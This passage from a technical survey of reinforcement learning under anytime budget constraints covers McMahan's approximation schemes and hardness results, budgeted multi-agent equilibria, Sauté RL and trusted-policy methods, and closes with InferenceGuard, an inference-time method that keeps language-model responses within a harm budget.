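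For anytime constraints, the easier way to split a demand gives a much better bound, which McMahan's paper does not use. There is no partial value to round, so each step loses at most one unit and the unit can be as large as $\varepsilon/H$. The grid then has about $2H^2 r_{\max}/\varepsilon$ demands. For each step, state and action, the algorithm sorts the least peaks of all next states and demands, and raises the limit through this list once to find the answer for every current demand. Apart from a logarithmic factor for sorting, the total time is of order

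$$\frac{H^3 S^2 A\, r_{\max}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the larger model, this means sorting about ten billion entries in lists of half a million each, which an ordinary computer could do in well under a day.

### Why rounding rewards keeps the budget safe

Rounding a demand changes only how much reward the agent tries to earn. The recursion uses unrounded costs, so the least peak for a rounded demand is the true peak of an actual policy. If this peak is at most $B$, the policy never exceeds the budget. Rounding costs down, by contrast, makes the calculated peak lower than the true one.

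The two-leg trip shows what the agent gives up. With 10 units of fuel, $\varepsilon = 2$ and the easier split, the unit is 1, so the scheme considers only whole-number demands and rounds the best policy's value of 8.5 down to 8. Going slow and then fast also meets a demand of 8 and uses at most 8 units of fuel instead of 10, so the scheme returns that policy. The vehicle loses 0.5 in value and finishes with at least 2 units of fuel left. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the unit is 0.5 and the scheme finds the best policy.

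The scheme needs no margin in the budget, so it still finds a policy for a vehicle with exactly 5 units, where planning with a reduced budget found none.

If every reward is wrong by at most $\delta$, the value of every policy is wrong by at most $H\delta$. Errors in costs have no such limit, because a small change in costs can make the best value jump, as McMahan and Zhu identified.

As with the minimum budget, large costs do not slow the calculation down, even when a single cost is far larger than the budget. Rounding costs is efficient only when costs are not too large. Rounding rewards replaces that condition with one on rewards, which must either be similarly limited in size or never be negative.

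For discounted rewards over an endless run, McMahan cuts off the episode once the remaining rewards are negligible. To ensure the agent can stay within the strict budget after that point, McMahan also assumes that a zero-cost action is always available.

### Why one budget is different from two

When fuel and time have separate budgets, a demand may have no single lowest peak, just as a state may have no single minimum budget. McMahan's scheme allows costs with several components only if any two costs can be ranked. Ranking routes by fuel and using time only to break ties would meet this condition, but it would not enforce a separate limit on time.

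The impossibility result for two budgets relies on the fact that even finding a feasible policy is hard. With one budget, a feasible policy is easy to find, so the result does not apply.

### Open questions and later work

McMahan leaves open whether a scheme with an asymptotically better running time exists, whether efficient approximation really requires a time-space recursive cost, and whether some problems with several constraints are easier than the worst case. He also suggests average-case and smoothed analysis. Sorting the peaks partly answers the running-time question for anytime constraints, but it does not help with expected costs, where the split remains a knapsack problem.

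No published scheme seems to have improved on the 2024 running time. The algorithm in Mcmahan's 2025 follow-up records an artificial budget for the remaining steps instead of a value demand. For one constraint, its running-time bound is of order $H^7 S^6 A\,(c_{\max}-c_{\min})^3/\varepsilon^3$, where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest cost of a single step. This is larger than the 2024 bound when rewards and costs have similar ranges. The policy may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, but the algorithm preserves the full value and handles constraints that the 2024 scheme cannot.

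Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also carry a target from step to step, but for a different constraint. They limit the expected discounted cost of the rest of the run after every history that can occur, and the limit depends on the current state. In one example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal chance and then moves to a third, where it can earn a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in one starting state and 1 in the other. A policy can take the reward only if it remembers where the run began, and then only in half of all runs.

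The agent tracks the expected reward and expected cost still to come, and splits both among the next states. The resulting algorithm runs in polynomial time, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value, and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen $\delta$. The constraint applies to expected future cost, so the algorithm does not keep the running cost within a fixed budget.

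## Mixed constraints and several agents

McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that looks for the quickest route under three kinds of constraint at once: an anytime constraint on fuel, an expectation constraint on CO₂ emissions and a chance constraint on wear. McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm for any fixed number of such constraints, provided that each limit may be exceeded by a small amount.

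Random choices have no advantage under anytime constraints alone, but they can help when there is also an expectation constraint, which limits an average. Suppose that on the two-leg trip a fast leg emits 3 units of CO₂ and a slow leg emits 1, and that average emissions per trip must not exceed 4.5. With 10 units of fuel, the best policy without the emissions limit goes fast and then adapts to the fuel used, which emits 5 units on average. Going slow and then fast emits 4 and has a value of 8. Choosing between these two policies by a coin toss before the trip emits 4.5 on average, has a value of 8.25 and never uses more than 10 units of fuel. The best deterministic policy that meets both limits has a value of only 8.

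### Anytime limits on averages and probabilities

Expectation and chance constraints also have anytime versions, which apply to the running cost after every step. An anytime expectation constraint requires

$$\mathbb{E}[C_k] \le B \quad\text{for every } k = 1,\dots,H,$$

and an anytime chance constraint with tolerance $\delta$ requires

$$\mathbb{P}[C_k > B] \le \delta \quad\text{for every } k = 1,\dots,H.$$

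If no cost is negative, these versions are equivalent to the ordinary ones, because neither the average accumulated cost nor the probability of being over budget ever falls. They matter when an agent can recover costs. In the following plans, the budget is 10, the tolerance is 0.1, and the agent always recovers 6 at the second step.

| Cost at step 1 | Average | Probability of exceeding 10 | Anytime expectation | Anytime chance | Strict anytime |
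|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 1 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 4 or 14, with equal chance | 9 | 0.5 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 200 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 20 | 0.1 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 14 with probability 0.1, otherwise 4 | 5 | 0.1 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

The plan that always costs 14 ends at 8, so it would satisfy all the constraints that look only at the final total.

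An anytime chance constraint allows rare overruns, so it is less restrictive than the strict form. But it limits the probability of an overrun at each step separately, and different episodes can go over budget at different steps. With a per-step limit of $\delta = 0.01$ and 50 steps, up to half of all episodes could exceed the budget at some point. Limiting the probability that the running cost ever exceeds $B$ would prevent this.

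An anytime expectation constraint still lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. Gan and Mandal avoid this by limiting expected future cost, but their limit does not count past costs, so an agent that has already spent 14 may spend as much from that point as one that has spent nothing.

### Full value with a small overrun

A policy is an $(\alpha,\beta)$ bicriteria approximation if its value is at least $V^* - \alpha$ and its cost is at most $B + \beta$. Mcmahan's algorithm achieves $(0,\varepsilon)$, so the agent loses no reward compared with the best policy that respects the limits exactly. The cost here is the peak cost for an anytime constraint and the average total for an expectation constraint. Under a chance constraint both the budget and the tolerance may slip:

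$$\mathbb{P}[C_H > B + \varepsilon] \le \delta + \varepsilon .$$

With a tolerance of 0.01, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 could therefore double the frequency of breaches.

The running cost is not enough to plan under an expectation constraint. Where McMahan's 2024 scheme gives the agent a value demand, this algorithm gives it an artificial budget $b$ for all costs from the current step onwards. When the agent takes an action with cost $c$, it also assigns a new budget $b_{s'}$ to each possible next state $s'$. For an expectation constraint these budgets must satisfy

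$$c + \sum_{s'} P(s')\, b_{s'} \le b ,$$

and for an anytime constraint they must satisfy

$$c + \max\Big(0,\ \max_{s'\ \text{possible}} b_{s'}\Big) \le b .$$

Under the anytime constraint, every possible next state can receive the whole remaining budget, because only one of them will occur. With several constraints, the agent keeps a separate artificial budget for each. If costs are random, the new budgets also depend on the cost actually incurred.

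Suppose the vehicle on the two-leg trip has 10 units of fuel and may emit 5 units of CO₂ on average. A fast first leg emits 3, which leaves an average of 2 for the second. The vehicle can allot 3 units of CO₂ to the case where the first leg used 4 units of fuel, leaving 6, and 1 unit to the case where it used 8, leaving 2. It can then go fast in the first case and slow in the second, for the full value of 8.5.

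For a chance constraint, the state also includes the running cost, and a breach at the end of the episode counts as a cost of 1. The expected cost is then the probability of a breach, so the artificial budget is also a probability. With a tolerance of 0.25 for the trip, the vehicle can go fast on the first leg and allow a breach probability of 0 in the 4-unit case and 0.5 in the 8-unit case. In the 8-unit case, it goes fast on the second leg with probability 1/2. This policy has a value of 9.75, compared with 8.5 at zero tolerance and 11 at a tolerance of 0.5.

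The algorithm finds a good split in the same way as for value demands, but it rounds costs instead of rewards. After processing each next state, it rounds the partial cost up to a multiple of a unit $\ell$, and it accepts a split whose total cost is at most $b + (S+1)\ell$. The errors add up as they did for value demands, so setting $\ell = \varepsilon/(H(S+1)+1)$ keeps the total overrun within $\varepsilon$.

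### How many constraints the algorithm can handle

For $m$ constraints, Mcmahan's bound on the running time is

$$O\!\left(\frac{H^{6m+1} S^{4m+2} A\,(c_{\max}-c_{\min})^{3m}}{\varepsilon^{3m}}\right).$$

With 10 steps, 5 states, 2 actions, costs between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a billion operations per second, this bound is about five minutes for one constraint and about 6,000 years for two. The bound is even larger for a chance constraint, because $S$ then counts pairs of state and rounded running cost.

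According to Mcmahan's abstract, the polynomial-time result covers the anytime variants, but the theorem does not establish this for anytime expectation constraints. The paper represents one such constraint as $H$ expectation constraints, one for each step, so $m = H$ and the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. If random policies are acceptable, linear programming avoids this growth. The average running cost after each step is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action at each step, so the program needs only $H$ extra inequalities and can be solved exactly in polynomial time.

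The treatment of anytime chance constraints has a different flaw. The recursion adds 1 for every step at which the running cost is over budget, so it limits the expected number of such steps. An episode that goes over at step 41 of 50 and stays over counts ten times. This limit is stricter than the definition, so the algorithm can miss policies that the definition allows. A single constraint could limit the probability of ever exceeding the budget if the state recorded whether a breach had already occurred and the recursion counted only the first one.

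The recursion for episode-end constraints also needs correcting when costs can be negative. It starts its running maximum at 0, which in effect enforces the anytime constraint instead. Starting at minus infinity and skipping impossible next states fixes this.

### Why the hardness results still hold

Finding a policy that satisfies two anytime constraints exactly is NP-hard, but McMahan's algorithm may exceed both budgets. With $\varepsilon < 1$ it would solve the Partition problem exactly, but its running time grows with the cube of the cost range for each constraint, which for 30-digit numbers is far from polynomial in the length of the input. McMahan therefore assumes that costs are at most polynomial in the input size. McMahan and Zhu had already shown that this kind of limit is necessary.

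The number of constraints must also stay fixed, because finding even an approximately feasible policy is NP-hard when that number grows with the size of the problem. McMahan proves this with the Hamiltonian path problem, a version of the Hamiltonian cycle problem in which the route need not return to its start. The agent moves along the network for as many steps as there are points, and each point has its own constraint. Each visit to a point costs 1 against that point's budget of 1, so a feasible policy must visit every point exactly once. Allowing an overrun of 0.5 doesn't change this, because a second visit would exceed the budget by 1. Scaling up the costs and budgets extends the proof to larger permitted overruns.

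Mcmahan extends the scheme to states that vary continuously, such as a position on a road, if rewards, costs and transition probabilities change only gradually with the state. The algorithm divides the range into a grid and can lose up to $\varepsilon$ in value and exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$. For anytime constraints, the required grid also depends on the smallest positive transition probability between grid points. That probability can shrink as the grid becomes finer, and Mcmahan gives no general lower bound for it.

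### Several agents with their own budgets

A Markov game extends an MDP to several agents, called players. At each step every player chooses an action, and the combination, or joint action, determines everyone's rewards and costs and the probabilities of the next state. In *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, McMahan gives each player $i$ a budget $B_i$ and calls a joint policy feasible if

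$$\mathbb{P}\left[C_{i,k} \le B_i \text{ for every player } i \text{ and every step } k\right] = 1 .$$

A one-step game shows how the players' choices interact. Two drivers, each with 7 units of fuel, choose between a bridge and a detour. The bridge is quicker, but a queue forms if both take it.

| Driver A | Driver B | Fuel used by A and B | Reward for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Bridge | 8 and 8 | 3.5 and 3.5 |
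| Bridge | Detour | 4 and 6 | 5 and 3 |
| Detour | Bridge | 6 and 4 | 3 and 5 |
| Detour | Detour | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |

Either driver can safely take the bridge, but only if the other does not. If each driver decided by an independent coin toss, both would take the bridge in a quarter of all trips, so that policy is not feasible. A traffic light that sends exactly one driver over the bridge is feasible, and if it picks the driver at random, each earns 4 on average.

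An anytime-constrained equilibrium is a feasible joint policy from which no player can gain by changing policy alone while keeping the joint policy feasible. Sending A over the bridge and B on the detour is an equilibrium because A would lose by switching and B cannot switch without exceeding the budget. Sending both on the detour is not an equilibrium, because either driver could switch to the bridge within budget and earn 5. The random traffic light is also an equilibrium. McMahan's definition allows such a shared signal, whereas players in a Nash equilibrium choose independently.

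The definition excludes a change of policy if it would break any player's budget, not just the budget of the player who makes it. Suppose A drives a truck with 20 units of fuel and takes the detour while B takes the bridge. A could switch to the bridge, stay well within budget and earn 3.5 instead of 3, but B would then run out of fuel. McMahan's definition rules out this switch, so the original arrangement counts as an equilibrium even though A could gain by switching. The definition describes drivers who respect each other's limits, or a system that makes them do so.

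*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* states that an equilibrium with shared signals exists whenever some joint policy is feasible. For expected costs, *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) requires a stronger condition, that each player can satisfy their own constraints whatever the others do. The drivers meet this condition here because the detour never uses more than 6 units.

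McMahan also claims that a Nash equilibrium exists whenever some feasible policy lets the players choose independently. A small game contradicts this. Players A and B each pick 1, 2 or 3. A wins if the numbers match, and B wins if B's number is one higher, counting 1 as one higher than 3. Every other combination breaks a budget. From any safe pair of numbers, the loser can switch to a safe winning number, so no fixed pair is an equilibrium. Independent random choices don't produce an equilibrium either. If A mixes 1 and 2, for example, B's only safe number is 2, and A would do better by always picking 2. The same reasoning applies to any other two numbers, and to B mixing instead of A. If either player mixes all three, the other has no safe number.

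### Finding a feasible joint policy

Deciding whether a feasible joint policy exists is NP-hard even in a two-player zero-sum game with one state and two joint actions. McMahan's proof reuses the Partition reduction, assigning one of its two budgets to each player. At each step, player A chooses which player incurs that step's cost, and player B has only one action. The proof doesn't use rewards, so they can all be zero.

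The exact algorithm first searches for all feasible behaviour. As in the single-agent method, it works forwards from the start and follows only actions that cannot immediately exceed a budget, but each node now combines the step, the state and the running costs of all players. Working backwards, it then applies these rules:

- A node at the end of the episode passes.
- A joint action passes if every possible outcome leads to a node that passes.
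- An earlier node passes if at least one of its joint actions passes.

A feasible policy exists exactly when the starting node passes. Feasible policies can use exactly the nodes and actions that pass and remain reachable from the start. McMahan bounds the time for this search by $O((HSAD)^2)$, where $A$ is the number of joint actions and $D$ is now the number of combinations of running costs within the budgets.

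A value of minus infinity is enough to mark dead ends for a single agent, but with several agents it can mislead an algorithm that looks for equilibria. Suppose two players each have a button and avoid a dead end only if both press. If neither presses, both have a value of minus infinity, and neither can raise it alone. The dead end then looks like an equilibrium, although pressing both buttons would be feasible. Removing dead ends before looking for equilibria prevents this.

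### Computing an equilibrium

After the search, the algorithm works backwards through the remaining nodes and solves a linear program at each. Its variables are the probabilities $\sigma(a)$ of the permitted joint actions. Let $u_i(a)$ be player $i$'s immediate reward plus expected later reward after joint action $a$. For every player $i$ and every alternative action $a_i'$, the program requires

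$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\big[u_i(a) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \ge 0 ,$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions. Switching to $a_i'$ therefore brings no gain on average. If the switch could break a budget, its value is minus infinity and the inequality holds automatically. The resulting policy remains an equilibrium after every history that a feasible policy can produce, so the players can continue from there even if one of them has made an unexpected but safe move.

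The linear program has no objective, so it may return a poor equilibrium. For example, a traffic light might send both drivers on the detour 98% of the time and each driver alone over the bridge 1% of the time. Each then earns 3.02 on average instead of 4. This still counts as an equilibrium because a driver who ignored the light and always took the bridge would meet the other there once in a hundred trips and run out of fuel, so the definition excludes that change. In this one-step game, maximising total reward in the linear program would avoid the poor equilibrium.

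With a fixed number of players, the exact algorithm is fast if costs have few digits, as it is for one agent. It also takes polynomial time for any number of players if both the precision of costs and the number of steps are fixed. McMahan claims that fixing the precision is enough, but $D$ also depends on the number of steps. If 20 players can each incur a cost of 0 or 1 at each of 20 steps, and the budgets are large enough, there are $21^{20}$, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$, combinations of running costs, although the game has only about a million joint actions.

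McMahan rounds down costs with many digits, as in the single-agent scheme. Each player's running cost may then exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$. The result remains an equilibrium against all changes that respect the original budgets, because rounding down never makes such a change infeasible. With a fixed number of players, the algorithm takes polynomial time under the same kind of limit on single costs as for one agent. It also requires the players' costs to be independent given the state and joint action, which would not be true of two vehicles in the same headwind.

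Unlike the single-agent scheme, this approximation does not guarantee that the players do at least as well as under the exact budgets. In the bridge example, $\varepsilon = 3$ gives a rounding unit of 3, so 8 units of fuel are rounded down to 6 and both drivers may cross together. Crossing the bridge is then better for each driver whatever the other does, and both crossing is the only equilibrium of the rounded game. Each driver earns 3.5, compared with 4 under the random traffic light, and needs 8 units of fuel, which is more than the 7 the tank holds.

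## Tests on small instances and on learned policies

Running-time bounds cover the worst case, and an algorithm may run much faster on ordinary problems. McMahan and Zhu tested theirs on small planning problems in which the agent knows every cost in advance. Other researchers trained neural networks to stay within a budget while controlling simulated machines or generating text. A trained network relies on samples, so proofs about exact solutions do not automatically apply to it.

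### Random knapsack problems

McMahan and Zhu used the knapsack problems from their hardness proof, in which the agent takes or leaves one item at each step. They drew each item's cost and reward at random between 0 and 1 before the episode and then kept them fixed.

The tests compared the exact method, the rounding scheme with a relative error of $\varepsilon$, and the strict variant, which plans with a smaller budget so that it never overspends. For each number of steps, the reported result is the worst from five or ten random problems.

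| Methods | Steps | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and rounding, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Up to 16 | 0.1 or 10 | With budget 10, same value; over 90 seconds for exact, about 0.01 for rounding |
| Exact and strict variant, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Up to 14 | 0.1 or 10 | Strict variant finds the best value in nearly every trial |
| Rounding and strict variant, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 10 to 50 | 0.1 or 10 | Values close together |
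| Rounding, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 10 to 100 | 100 | At most about 2 seconds |
| Rounding, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 10 to 100 | 100 | At most 0.0008 seconds |

The most impressive running times come from problems in which the budget hardly matters. With 16 steps, taking every item costs 8 on average and exceeds a budget of 10 in only about 4% of random problems. The best policy is therefore nearly always to take everything, so it is unsurprising that the methods agree. A budget of 0.1 does restrict the agent, but only one or two of the 16 items cost little enough to take at all, so the exact method is fast too.

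With a budget of 100 and at most 100 steps, no selection of items can exceed the budget. McMahan and Zhu point out that a problem is unconstrained when the number of steps times the highest cost is at most $B$, so checking that product would have made the whole computation unnecessary.

The trial is even less informative with $\varepsilon = 1$. The rounding unit is $\varepsilon B/H$, which is 1 at 100 steps and larger for shorter episodes. Every cost below 1 therefore rounds down to zero, and the algorithm has only one running cost to consider at each step. The 0.0008 seconds is the time it takes to go through at most 100 steps and pick the better of two rewards at each.

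The result for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is better evidence of the algorithm's speed. At 100 steps the unit is 0.1, and the rounded running cost can take about 450 values by the end of the episode. If the budget had restricted the agent, there could have been up to 1,001 values at each step, and the algorithm would have had perhaps four times as much work in total. That would probably still take less than a minute, so the rounding scheme can handle far longer episodes than the exact method can.

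### A comparison in which the budget matters

The trials with 20 to 50 steps and a budget of 10 are more informative. At 20 steps, taking every item exceeds the budget in about half of random problems, and at 30 or more it almost always does. At 50 steps, the items cost about 25 in total, so the agent has to choose carefully.

The exact method is too slow here, but the rounding scheme gives an upper bound on the value of the best feasible policy, and the strict variant gives a lower bound. McMahan and Zhu found the two values close together even in the worst of ten problems, so neither can be far from the best.

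In a typical problem with 50 steps, the best value is about 18, and one more unit of budget would add about 0.9. The strict variant plans with $10/1.1$, or 9.09 units, so by a rough estimate it should lose at most about 0.8, or 5% of the best value. This supports McMahan and Zhu's conjecture that the strict variant does well when costs are uniformly distributed.

The small gap does not show that the rounding scheme hardly exceeds the budget, though they also take it as evidence of this. The scheme's cost may reach 11 units. A policy with that cost would have a value only about 0.9 higher than that of the best feasible policy, and the two values would still look close on a graph. The highest running cost of each policy would have shown directly how far it exceeded the budget, if at all.

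These episodes are deterministic, so a fixed list of items is enough. The trials therefore leave out cases that need the augmented state. They also have only one state, one budget and no negative costs.

### Learned policies that track the remaining budget

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so a table with one row per state is impractical. In Sauté RL, Sootla and colleagues instead train a neural network that receives the remaining budget as an extra input. This input starts at 1 and falls at each step by that step's cost divided by the total budget. The agent gets its usual reward until the input drops below zero, and from then on it gets a fixed penalty at each step.

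The change affects only the simulated environment, so any standard learning algorithm can train the policy. Sootla and colleagues used PPO, TRPO and SAC, along with two algorithms that also learn a model of the environment. No cost is negative, and in the experiments they did not discount costs for Sauté RL, so the limit is an ordinary anytime constraint.

They compared it mainly with methods that limit average cost. Some subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjust the multiplier during training. Another, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), builds the limit into each policy update.

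| Task | Budget | Sauté RL | Methods that limit average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum while avoiding certain angles | 30 | No test episode over budget | Some episodes over budget |
| Balance a double pendulum | 40 | Best overall performance | Within budget on average, but with widely varying costs |
| Move a robot arm while avoiding a region | 10 | No test episode over budget | Within budget on average only |
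| Drive a small robot to a goal past hazards | 20 | A few episodes over budget | Better average reward, but regular overruns |

The last task comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot problems, and is the most complex of the four. The network receives 46 measurements of the robot and its surroundings, or 56 for a car-like robot. Most Sauté episodes earned as much reward as episodes with the adjusted-multiplier version of TRPO, but a few earned far less and pulled down the average. In these few, the policy seems to have sacrificed task performance to stay safe.

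The double pendulum shows that an average can hide overruns even in a deterministic environment. The policies trained with average limits had an acceptable average cost. They kept costs low from some starting positions, but from others they did the task as well as possible regardless of the limit, like a policy trained without one.

Sootla and colleagues describe the pendulum policies as safe with probability one because each policy stayed within budget in all 100 of its test episodes. A policy that exceeds its budget in 3% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent episodes without doing so, so the test supports a low breach rate but not a rate of zero.

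Two further experiments tested the parts of the method separately. Without the penalty, the policies behaved much like those of ordinary TRPO. With the penalty but without the extra input, the double-pendulum policy performed much worse and left much of the budget unused. The theory predicts this excessive caution for an agent that does not know its accumulated cost. On the single pendulum, removing the input made little difference. All test episodes began in nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at each step was similar across episodes.

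The extra input also lets one policy work with different budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well with budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although a few episodes went over budget. Training with a random budget between 5 and 100 in each episode led to fewer overruns.

### Why a penalty is not a guarantee

Sootla and colleagues prove that the best policy satisfies the constraint with probability one if the penalty is infinite and some policy has a finite expected cost under it. In practice the penalty must be a finite number, $n$. They also prove that the best value under a finite penalty approaches the best value under an infinite one as $n$ grows, but they acknowledge that the policy for a large $n$ may not always be a good approximation.

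The two-leg trip with 9 units of fuel shows why the size of the penalty matters. The best safe policy has a value of 8, while a fast first leg leads to an overrun if it uses 8 units.

Suppose a fast first leg uses 8 units with probability $q$, and an episode that goes over budget incurs a penalty of $n$. Going fast on both legs then has a value of

$$11 - qn ,$$

which is more than 8 whenever $qn < 3$. If $q = 1/2$, any penalty above 6 makes the safe policy better. If $q$ is one in a thousand, the penalty has to be above 3,000, and for one in a million it has to be above 3 million. An infinite penalty works for every positive $q$, but no single finite penalty does.

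A larger penalty $n$ does not always make a learned policy safer. On the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found fewer overruns as they raised $n$ from 0 to 100, but at 10,000 and 100,000 unusually high costs became more common again and task performance became less reliable. The differences were not large, and they attribute them to numerical problems in training, since the ordinary task cost of a step is between 0 and 1.

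Rare events can also be missing from the training data. If a fast first leg uses 8 units once in a million trips, there is about a 90% chance that this never happens in 100,000 training episodes. The agent then never incurs the penalty, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

Even with good data, the network only approximates the best policy. On the second leg of the trip, the vehicle can safely go fast with 5 units left but not with 4.9. A network's output usually changes gradually as its inputs change, so the network can easily choose the wrong speed near this threshold. PPO, TRPO and SAC also train policies that sample their actions from a probability distribution. If an unsafe action has any chance of being chosen, the policy violates the constraint, even if it does well on average.

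If the minimum budgets are known, a separate program can prevent these errors by blocking every proposed action that fails the minimum-budget test. The network then affects how much reward the agent earns but can no longer cause an overrun.

### Staying within a limit during training

Sauté RL does not prevent overruns while the agent is still learning, which Sootla and colleagues list as a limitation. A later paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), applies the same kind of extra state to exploration. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from a trusted policy, such as a set of rules that has controlled a cooling system for years, and limits how far the learner's cost may exceed what that policy would have incurred.

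Let $C_k^\dagger$ be the running cost that the trusted policy would have had after step $k$ under the same random events. The learner must satisfy

$$C_k \le (1+\lambda)\, C_k^\dagger + k b$$

after every step of every episode, including the first episodes of training. The numbers $\lambda$ and $b$ determine how much extra cost is acceptable. With $\lambda = 2$ and $b = 2$, if the trusted policy would have spent 5 in three steps, the learner may spend up to $3 \cdot 5 + 3 \cdot 2 = 21$.

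The learner never observes $C_k^\dagger$, because once it has acted differently from the trusted policy, it is in a different state and can only estimate what the trusted policy would have spent. Yang and colleagues therefore limit how much the learner's actions can differ from the trusted policy's. They assume that the learner knows upper limits on how quickly costs and next states change with the state and action, and on how far apart two runs of the trusted policy can get after starting from slightly different states.

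These limits give a number $\Gamma_k$, the most that one unit of difference in the action at step $k$ can add to the cost of that step and all later ones. The learner keeps an allowance $D_k$ and may take action $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$\Gamma_k\, \lVert a - \pi^\dagger(s) \rVert \le D_k ,$$

where $\pi^\dagger(s)$ is the trusted policy's action and the double bars denote the distance between the two actions. If the network proposes an action outside this range, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest one inside.

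The allowance starts at $\lambda c_{\min} + b$, where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest possible cost of a step, and grows by the same amount at every step. Suppose this amount is 4 and $\Gamma_k$ is always 2. At the first step, the action may differ from the trusted one by up to 2 units. If it differs by 0.5 units, it uses 1 of the allowance. The remaining 3 plus the new 4 make 7, so the second action may differ by up to 3.5 units.

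Observed costs can increase the allowance further. If the learner has stayed close to the trusted policy and still incurred high costs, the trusted policy's costs must also have been high, so the limit is higher than the learner could assume at the start.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on the problem of choosing how much computing work a simulated data centre should do each hour. Postponing work can reduce carbon emissions but makes customers wait longer, and this delay is the cost. The trusted policy does as much work as possible straight away. The researchers used records of renewable generation in California and demand on Microsoft's Azure cloud from 2019, trained for 4,000 episodes, and held back two months of data for testing.

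With the allowance in place, no test episode exceeded the limit, even when the network was untrained and its proposals were essentially random. A method that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 27.5% of episodes with $\lambda = 2$ and in 58.6% with $\lambda = 6$. A larger $\lambda$ loosens both this limit and the limit on expected cost, so that method could choose riskier policies. Without a limit on cost, the worst test episode cost 5,016, compared with 35 for the trusted policy.

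Keeping within the limit at every step lowers reward. Yang and colleagues measure the shortfall relative to a policy trained without constraints. The shortfall shrank as they loosened the limit, and it was smaller when the network trained under the allowance than when it trained without constraints and the algorithm corrected its actions only afterwards. In a second simulation, of a small data centre that runs AI models partly on stored renewable energy, the method that limited expected cost lost less reward than the one that enforced the limit at every step.

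The guarantee depends on the known limits. Overestimating how quickly costs can change keeps the learner safe but makes it too cautious, while underestimating it can lead to overruns. In the data-centre simulation, the cost grows with the square of the waiting work, so its rate of change is limited only if the amount of waiting work is also limited.

The constraint is also relative to the trusted policy's cost, so a vehicle whose trusted policy sometimes runs out of fuel could satisfy it and still be stranded. Enforcing a fixed budget requires knowing the trusted policy's worst-case cost. If that is at most 35 over 24 steps, then $\lambda = 2$ and $b = 2$ keep the learner's cost within $3 \cdot 35 + 24 \cdot 2 = 153$. A budget of 100 would require smaller values.

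### Learning when the costs are unknown

Yang and colleagues argue that no algorithm can guarantee an anytime constraint without some knowledge of the system. For example, suppose an agent with a budget of 10 can either do nothing, at no cost, or try an action that costs either 1 or 1,000. It can learn the cost only by trying the action, which would exceed the budget if the cost is 1,000. But if it never tries the action, it forgoes the reward even when the cost is 1.

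An agent can learn safely if it knows both an upper limit on the cost of every action it may try and a way to finish the episode that is certain to fit within the remaining budget. The minimum-budget test then prevents overruns while the agent learns the rewards and the exact probabilities.

If the upper limits are much too high, the agent may be unable to correct them. Suppose the vehicle on the two-leg trip has 10 units of fuel. It knows how much fuel each slow leg uses, but only knows that a fast leg never uses more than 8. It can safely go fast and then slow, because $8 + 2 = 10$. It can't try a fast second leg, because even after a slow first leg it has only 7 units left, so it never learns that a fast second leg uses just 5. Its best safe policy has a value of 6, compared with 8.5 if it knew the true costs.

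A single trip with a larger tank of 11 units would let the vehicle go slow on the first leg, keep 8 units in reserve and try the fast second leg safely. If the cost of an action never varies, one trial is enough to learn it, and the vehicle can use the result on every later trip. But if the cost is random, no number of trials can rule out 8 units, so the original limit still applies.

McMahan and Zhu leave open how an agent can learn without overspending. The answer depends partly on which limits an engineer can establish beforehand and how much reward the agent loses if those limits are loose.

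### A harm budget for generated text

A language model produces text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. A second model assigns a cost to harmful text, and the total cost of a response must not exceed a budget. As in Sauté RL, they add the remaining budget to the state. They choose among the texts the language model generates, without retraining it.

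InferenceGuard generates several continuations, each a block of tokens, and keeps the most promising ones for the next round. A small neural network, called a critic, predicts how likely a response that begins this way is to finish within budget and how useful it will be. If the predicted chance of finishing within budget is 50% or less, the continuation gets a large penalty. When no continuation appears safe, the method stops the language model from repeating the same tokens in the same places, so that it produces something different.

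Looking ahead in this way was important. Ji and colleagues also tried adding the remaining budget to two existing methods that choose one token at a time, and found it ineffective. The remaining budget has no effect on these methods until it is used up, and by then they cannot take back the tokens that used it.

The tests used a standard set of prompts with 3,400 test cases and a budget of 10. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within budget with Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model without safety training, and all of them with Beaver-7B-v3, a model trained to be safe. Both rates were the highest among the methods tested, and with Beaver, InferenceGuard also had the highest reward. Some of the comparison methods weighed usefulness against harm with a fixed multiplier. These could have a reasonable average cost, but each produced some responses over budget. Another method, ARGS, was safe mainly because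 its answers were very short, and its reward was low.

About one Alpaca response in eleven went over budget, although the title and abstract describe safety as holding "almost surely". The theorem covers an exactly optimal policy under an infinite penalty, but InferenceGuard searches a limited number of continuations, uses a finite penalty and relies on a critic that can be wrong. Even with a perfect critic, a threshold of 50% would be too loose, because a continuation with a 49% chance of going over budget would pass.

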